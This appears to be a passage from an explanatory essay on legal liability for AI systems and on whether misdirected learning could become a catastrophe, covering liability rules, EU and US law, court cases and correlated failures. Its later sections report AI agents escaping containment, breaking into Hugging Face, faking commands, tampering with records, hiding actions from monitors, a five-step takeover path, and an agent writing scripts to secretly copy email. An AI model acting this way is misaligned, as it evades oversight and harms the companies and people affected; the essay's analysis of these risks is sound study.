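B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ and P₁ are the chances of harm without it and with it, and L is the size of the loss.

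Suppose a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of learning something that costs other people $4 million. A monitoring system would halve that chance for $30,000 a year. The system would prevent an average loss of $40,000 a year (0.01 × $4 million), so a careful company would buy it. That leaves another $40,000 a year in average losses, and the liability rule determines who bears them. In the table, the agent earns the company $60,000 a year before these costs.

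| Rule | Cost of monitoring | Company pays victims, on average | Victims bear, on average | Company's yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $30,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $30,000 profit |
| Strict liability | $30,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $10,000 loss |

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. It would buy the monitoring system under a negligence rule too, but only strict liability gives it a reason to withdraw an agent that costs society more than it earns. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a negligence rule encourages people to be careful but not to do less of a dangerous activity.

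The table assumes that somebody knows the 2% figure, which is usually the hardest number to find for misdirected learning. The table also shows pure strict liability, whereas product liability law generally requires the victim to prove a defect. For design defects, many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, which makes the test close to negligence.

Other legal rules do depend on a mental state. If liability requires an intention and software has none, a company could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging the program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that nobody owes less care for using a machine instead of a person. They would hold the people and companies that design and use the program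 responsible.

A court could apply their proposal without deciding whether Samuel was right about the will, or which of the five grades of intention applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their standard is less clear where no human does a comparable job. We know roughly what to expect of a careful driver, but no human sorts posts for millions of people at once, so we have no similar benchmark for a system that ranks feeds.

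### Products that keep changing

Product liability traditionally depends on the product's condition when it was sold. A manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later, and a machine that learns after release may develop a defect months after it leaves the factory.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias reached nearly the opposite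 conclusion, that such unpredictability would excuse the maker, even though the maker chose to sell a product with that trait.

A manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controlled. If continuous learning substantially changes a product, the recitals treat the product as newly released at the time of the change. A court can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

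Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what was knowable, not what the manufacturer knew, so Turing's teacher would not be excused by ignorance alone. A maker of coding agents would now have trouble arguing that nobody could have discovered reward hacking.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination by itself. The patient might have a claim if a defective mail filter hid her appointment and she became ill as a result, but the shopkeeper with the generous refund agent would need another legal basis because the loss was purely financial.

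EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. The rules won't be identical everywhere, because the directive lets countries restrict the defence for undiscoverable defects in some circumstances. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw it, so national law still largely governs these claims.

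Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to act before anybody is hurt. They must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. One such measure is the correction to the police urn, which allowed for where the city had sent its patrols.

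This duty was due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation, because under the liability directive a breach of mandatory safety rules can create a presumption that the product is defective. For at least the first year, victims probably won't be able to use a breach of Article 15(4) in this way. Most chatbots and social media feeds are not high-risk systems under the Act, so two of the best-documented kinds of feedback loop fall largely outside it.

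The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance, a power Congress gave it in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

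Suppose a program finds strokes in brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of scans before any hospital receives it. This partly answers Wiener's complaint about speed, because people do their criticism before the machine changes. But the safeguard depends on the test. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have passed a test on hospital records held back from training, however carefully its maker followed such a plan.

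### What courts have found so far

American courts have started to hear cases about harm from AI systems, though few have reached a finding about learned behaviour. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit decides only that the claim could succeed if its allegations are true.

The largest award came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida in which a car using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. It found a design defect and a failure to warn, but the plaintiffs concentrated on where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot and what it told them about the system, so the verdict doesn't establish that the car had learned something wrong.

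*Garcia v. Character Technologies* comes closer. Megan Garcia alleged that chatbots on the Character.AI app had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into a harmful relationship that contributed to his suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and other families, so no court decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

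In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide and that the company had designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for flattery, but the company's admission about one update doesn't prove what happened in Adam's conversations.

Claims about social media feeds face another obstacle in the US, where a law known as Section 230 generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In August 2024 a federal appeals court let part of a case against TikTok continue after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had allegedly recommended to her. The court considered the recommendations to be TikTok's own speech. In February 2025 another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm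 had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, because it thought the claim treated Facebook as a publisher. Neither court decided whether a feed had caused the deaths.

Discrimination law doesn't always require intent. Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from the company Workday rejected him and other older job applicants because of their age. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue one based on the software's unequal effects. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. She has not found that the software discriminated. If Mobley can prove the unequal effect, he won't also have to prove that anyone at Workday intended it.

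The clearest ruling on something a model had learned to do favoured the developer. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, because he had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had quickly established that the story was untrue. The court also found that Walters had failed to show negligence, harm to himself, or "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

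Walters had argued that it was careless to release a system known to invent things about people. The court objected that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and refused to impose such strict liability under the name of negligence. Even someone who lost a job because of such an error might therefore get nothing from a developer that had taken reasonable care.

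## Could unintended errors of learning become a catastrophe?

A misplaced letter or an unjustified refund does local harm. A catastrophe, meaning here death or damage on the scale of a major war or a pandemic, takes more than a machine that has learned the wrong thing. A rough sum shows what else it takes:

total harm = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × harm from each wrong decision × hours until somebody stops it

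Machines make more decisions when they are fast and widely deployed. If many copies of a machine have the same error, the proportion of wrong decisions can jump from almost none to almost all. Each wrong decision does more harm if the machine has access to something dangerous, such as weapons or a power grid. The harm also continues for longer if nobody notices the problem or nobody can reverse it, which was Wiener's worry about machines that act faster than people can understand them.

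Because these numbers multiply, keeping one very low keeps the total low. The health-cost algorithm affected a huge number of people for years, but it decided only who got extra help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked quickly and in large numbers, but they controlled nothing that could kill thousands of people, and OpenAI could shut them down once it knew about them.

### A hundred errors a day

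If copies of one machine make a billion decisions a day and, on average, one in ten million is wrong, they make about 100 errors a day. When the errors are independent, the daily total stays close to 100. But the average could also be 100 if the copies almost never fail and then all fail together.

| How the errors happen | Errors on a typical day | Errors on the worst day in a century | Average per day |
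|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | about 100 | about 140 | 100 |
| Every copy is wrong for 32 seconds, once in ten years | 0 | 365,000 | 100 |
| Every copy is wrong for five minutes, once in a century | 0 | 3.65 million | 100 |

If repair crews can fix 1,000 errors a day, they will easily keep up with independent errors, but 365,000 errors at once would take them a year. Some systems would fail before then. For example, a power grid can keep running after losing one substation, but not after losing all of them. The rough sum above understates this danger because it only adds up the harm from each error.

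Shared errors are also harder to find in advance. An inspector who watched the independent machines for a day would count about 100 errors and have a good idea of the error rate. An inspector who watched the machines that fail once in ten years could easily go nine years, and more than three trillion decisions, without seeing a mistake.

Copies of a learning machine tend to fail together because they have the same parameters, and one bad update can reach them all. For example, OpenAI rolled out a flattering version of GPT-4o to users in two days. Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

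The danger is older than language models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two examples. In the 2000s, programs called worms copied themselves from one computer to the next, exploiting the fact that so many ran Microsoft Windows. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. These shorten the time that trading programs can all be wrong together, though they don't make any of the programs more accurate.

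### An error that resists correction

A capable system that has learned the wrong aim is more worrying than an ordinary error, which doesn't resist correction. The CoinRun agent dodged obstacles skilfully on its way to the wrong place, and a more skilful agent would have got there more often. Like the coffee-fetching robot, a capable system with the wrong aim may resist correction because correction would obstruct that aim. It might hide what it is doing or interfere with the people and programs that monitor it, so stopping it could take a very long time.

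The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts, gives some support to this concern. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts consider autonomous systems particularly risky because people can less easily intervene and limit the damage. They also found that systems had become better at working on their own and that the risk of losing control of them remained.

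The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a UN scientific panel defined loss of control in September 2026 as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's conference that such events were already happening, citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI regained control, so if the incident met the panel's definition, it did so only temporarily.

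Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack, was much more alarmed. She stressed that this was her personal view, not that of her employer or fellow investigators. The incident felt to her more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far the behaviour had moved, not estimating that a takeover had a 50% chance.

The path she described has several steps:

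1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the operation.
4. The company hands more of its work to these models, until the agents control how it develops AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, so the agents could seize power.

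Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but gave no date for the other steps. She pointed out that people rely on the same records that the agents had tried to falsify to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

Her argument is strongest on the early steps, because agents have already communicated secretly, cooperated for days and tampered with evidence. The later steps also require people to keep supplying computers, delegating work and missing the warning signs, perhaps for years. We can't judge from one incident how likely that is. The agents would need a lasting reason to take control, whereas in July most of them were trying to pass a test.

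International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months with a persistent botnet (a network of computers that an intruder controls). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that November, the US homeland security secretary speculated on television that superintelligence might be responsible, but investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. These failures don't support Amodei's prediction, although they show how much one mundane fault can disrupt.

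### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research could show the risk is zero, though they don't claim to know that it is. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in the same sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance, if nobody intervened, was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of AI risk because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from.

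Their main argument is about how organisations adopt technology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI causes harm mainly when people put it to use, not while companies are developing it.
2. Where mistakes are costly, people adopt AI slowly and expect it to prove itself first on less important work.
3. A system that badly misunderstands what people want will fail at that stage, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it.
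4. Such a system will therefore not get far enough to cause a catastrophe.

They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, nobody will put it in charge of a factory.

There is good evidence that adoption can be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because companies could not safely learn from millions of crashes. Carelessness was also bad for business. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and its competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

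Other examples in the same essay are less reassuring. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer it was supposed to predict. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. People discovered the error only after the program had reached patients. Social media feeds also spread quickly despite their suspected harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that neither the market nor regulators dealt with them well. A feed is harder to blame for a riot than a car is for a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, an important omission here because armies control many of the most dangerous means of causing harm.

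The Hugging Face incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm comes mainly from deployment. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released and that nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but the agents in July were effective enough to break into another company.

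In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. So can an escaped agent, but their remedy for attackers should work against it too. They want society to become more resilient, for instance by fixing software flaws faster, helping hospitals and power companies defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures reduce the harm from each failure, whatever caused it. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few models and their shared weaknesses.

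One reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right. Slow adoption gives people time to correct errors in the uses they control, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use the time well.

### Scattered accidents or a consistent aim?

Another reason to doubt that errors would become a catastrophe is that they may be too disorganised. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

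error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much its results differ from each other. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Three invented heating controllers, all meant to keep a room at 20 °C, show how this works.

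| Controller | Temperatures it produces | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently hot | 30 °C every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always too hot, but by varying amounts | 34 °C or 22 °C, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Erratic | 30 °C or 10 °C, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All three have the same total error. If every room in a large building used the consistently hot controller, they would all overheat, whereas erratic controllers would leave some rooms hot and others cold. Bias is therefore the part of the error that copies of a model share when they do the same task, which is why they can all fail at once.

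Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

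The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty does not fully explain this. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

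Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. Averaging E answers reduces the variance to about 1/E of its original size but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but it can't correct an email that an agent has already sent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their findings are evidence against assuming that more capable systems will automatically pursue goals more consistently. But an industrial accident can still be a disaster if the machine controls something dangerous. A heating controller that overheats the room on some days and freezes the pipes on others is still unsafe. Their measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes overall.

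There is a bigger limitation for the question of misdirected learning. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further:

bias = departure from the training objective + difference between that objective and what people intended

The researchers believe there was little difference between the objective and the intention because their tasks mostly had clear right answers. But in the health-cost algorithm, that difference was the main problem. The researchers worry that it would also become the main problem as models become more capable, because better models would pursue a badly chosen objective more accurately. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors that come from rewarding the wrong thing.

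The models they tested date from 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later showed both patterns. Many had no clear plan, and a few refused to take part, but hundreds joined the attack and kept it up for days. The message board may have helped by letting agents build on one another's work, so that one agent's false start held the others back less. If so, the incoherence of one model working alone may be a poor guide to what a large group will do.

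### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to the attack is the best available evidence on whether makers notice and correct dangerous errors. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, six days after the breach of Hugging Face ended. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety.

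In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and internal use of them. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them do so. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

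OpenAI twice held up training of its most advanced models to work on safety, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will stop and redesign systems that misbehave. OpenAI also used AI agents to test its own defences by attacking them, an example of AI helping the defender. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

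But both pauses in training came after a model had escaped, and whatever OpenAI changed in August did not prevent the escape in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

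One flaw that came to light during the pause was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a great deal of web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. For months, the people who needed the fix did not have it, and they all shared the same weakness.

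Most of the repairs OpenAI described in October changed the agents' surroundings through software patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring. These repairs make escape harder, but they don't remove whatever training taught the models about escaping. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. If that is right, a company could correct every escape it sees and still miss the most serious ones.

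Changing what a model learns can also go wrong. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier, after its context was reset, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspected but was not certain that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.
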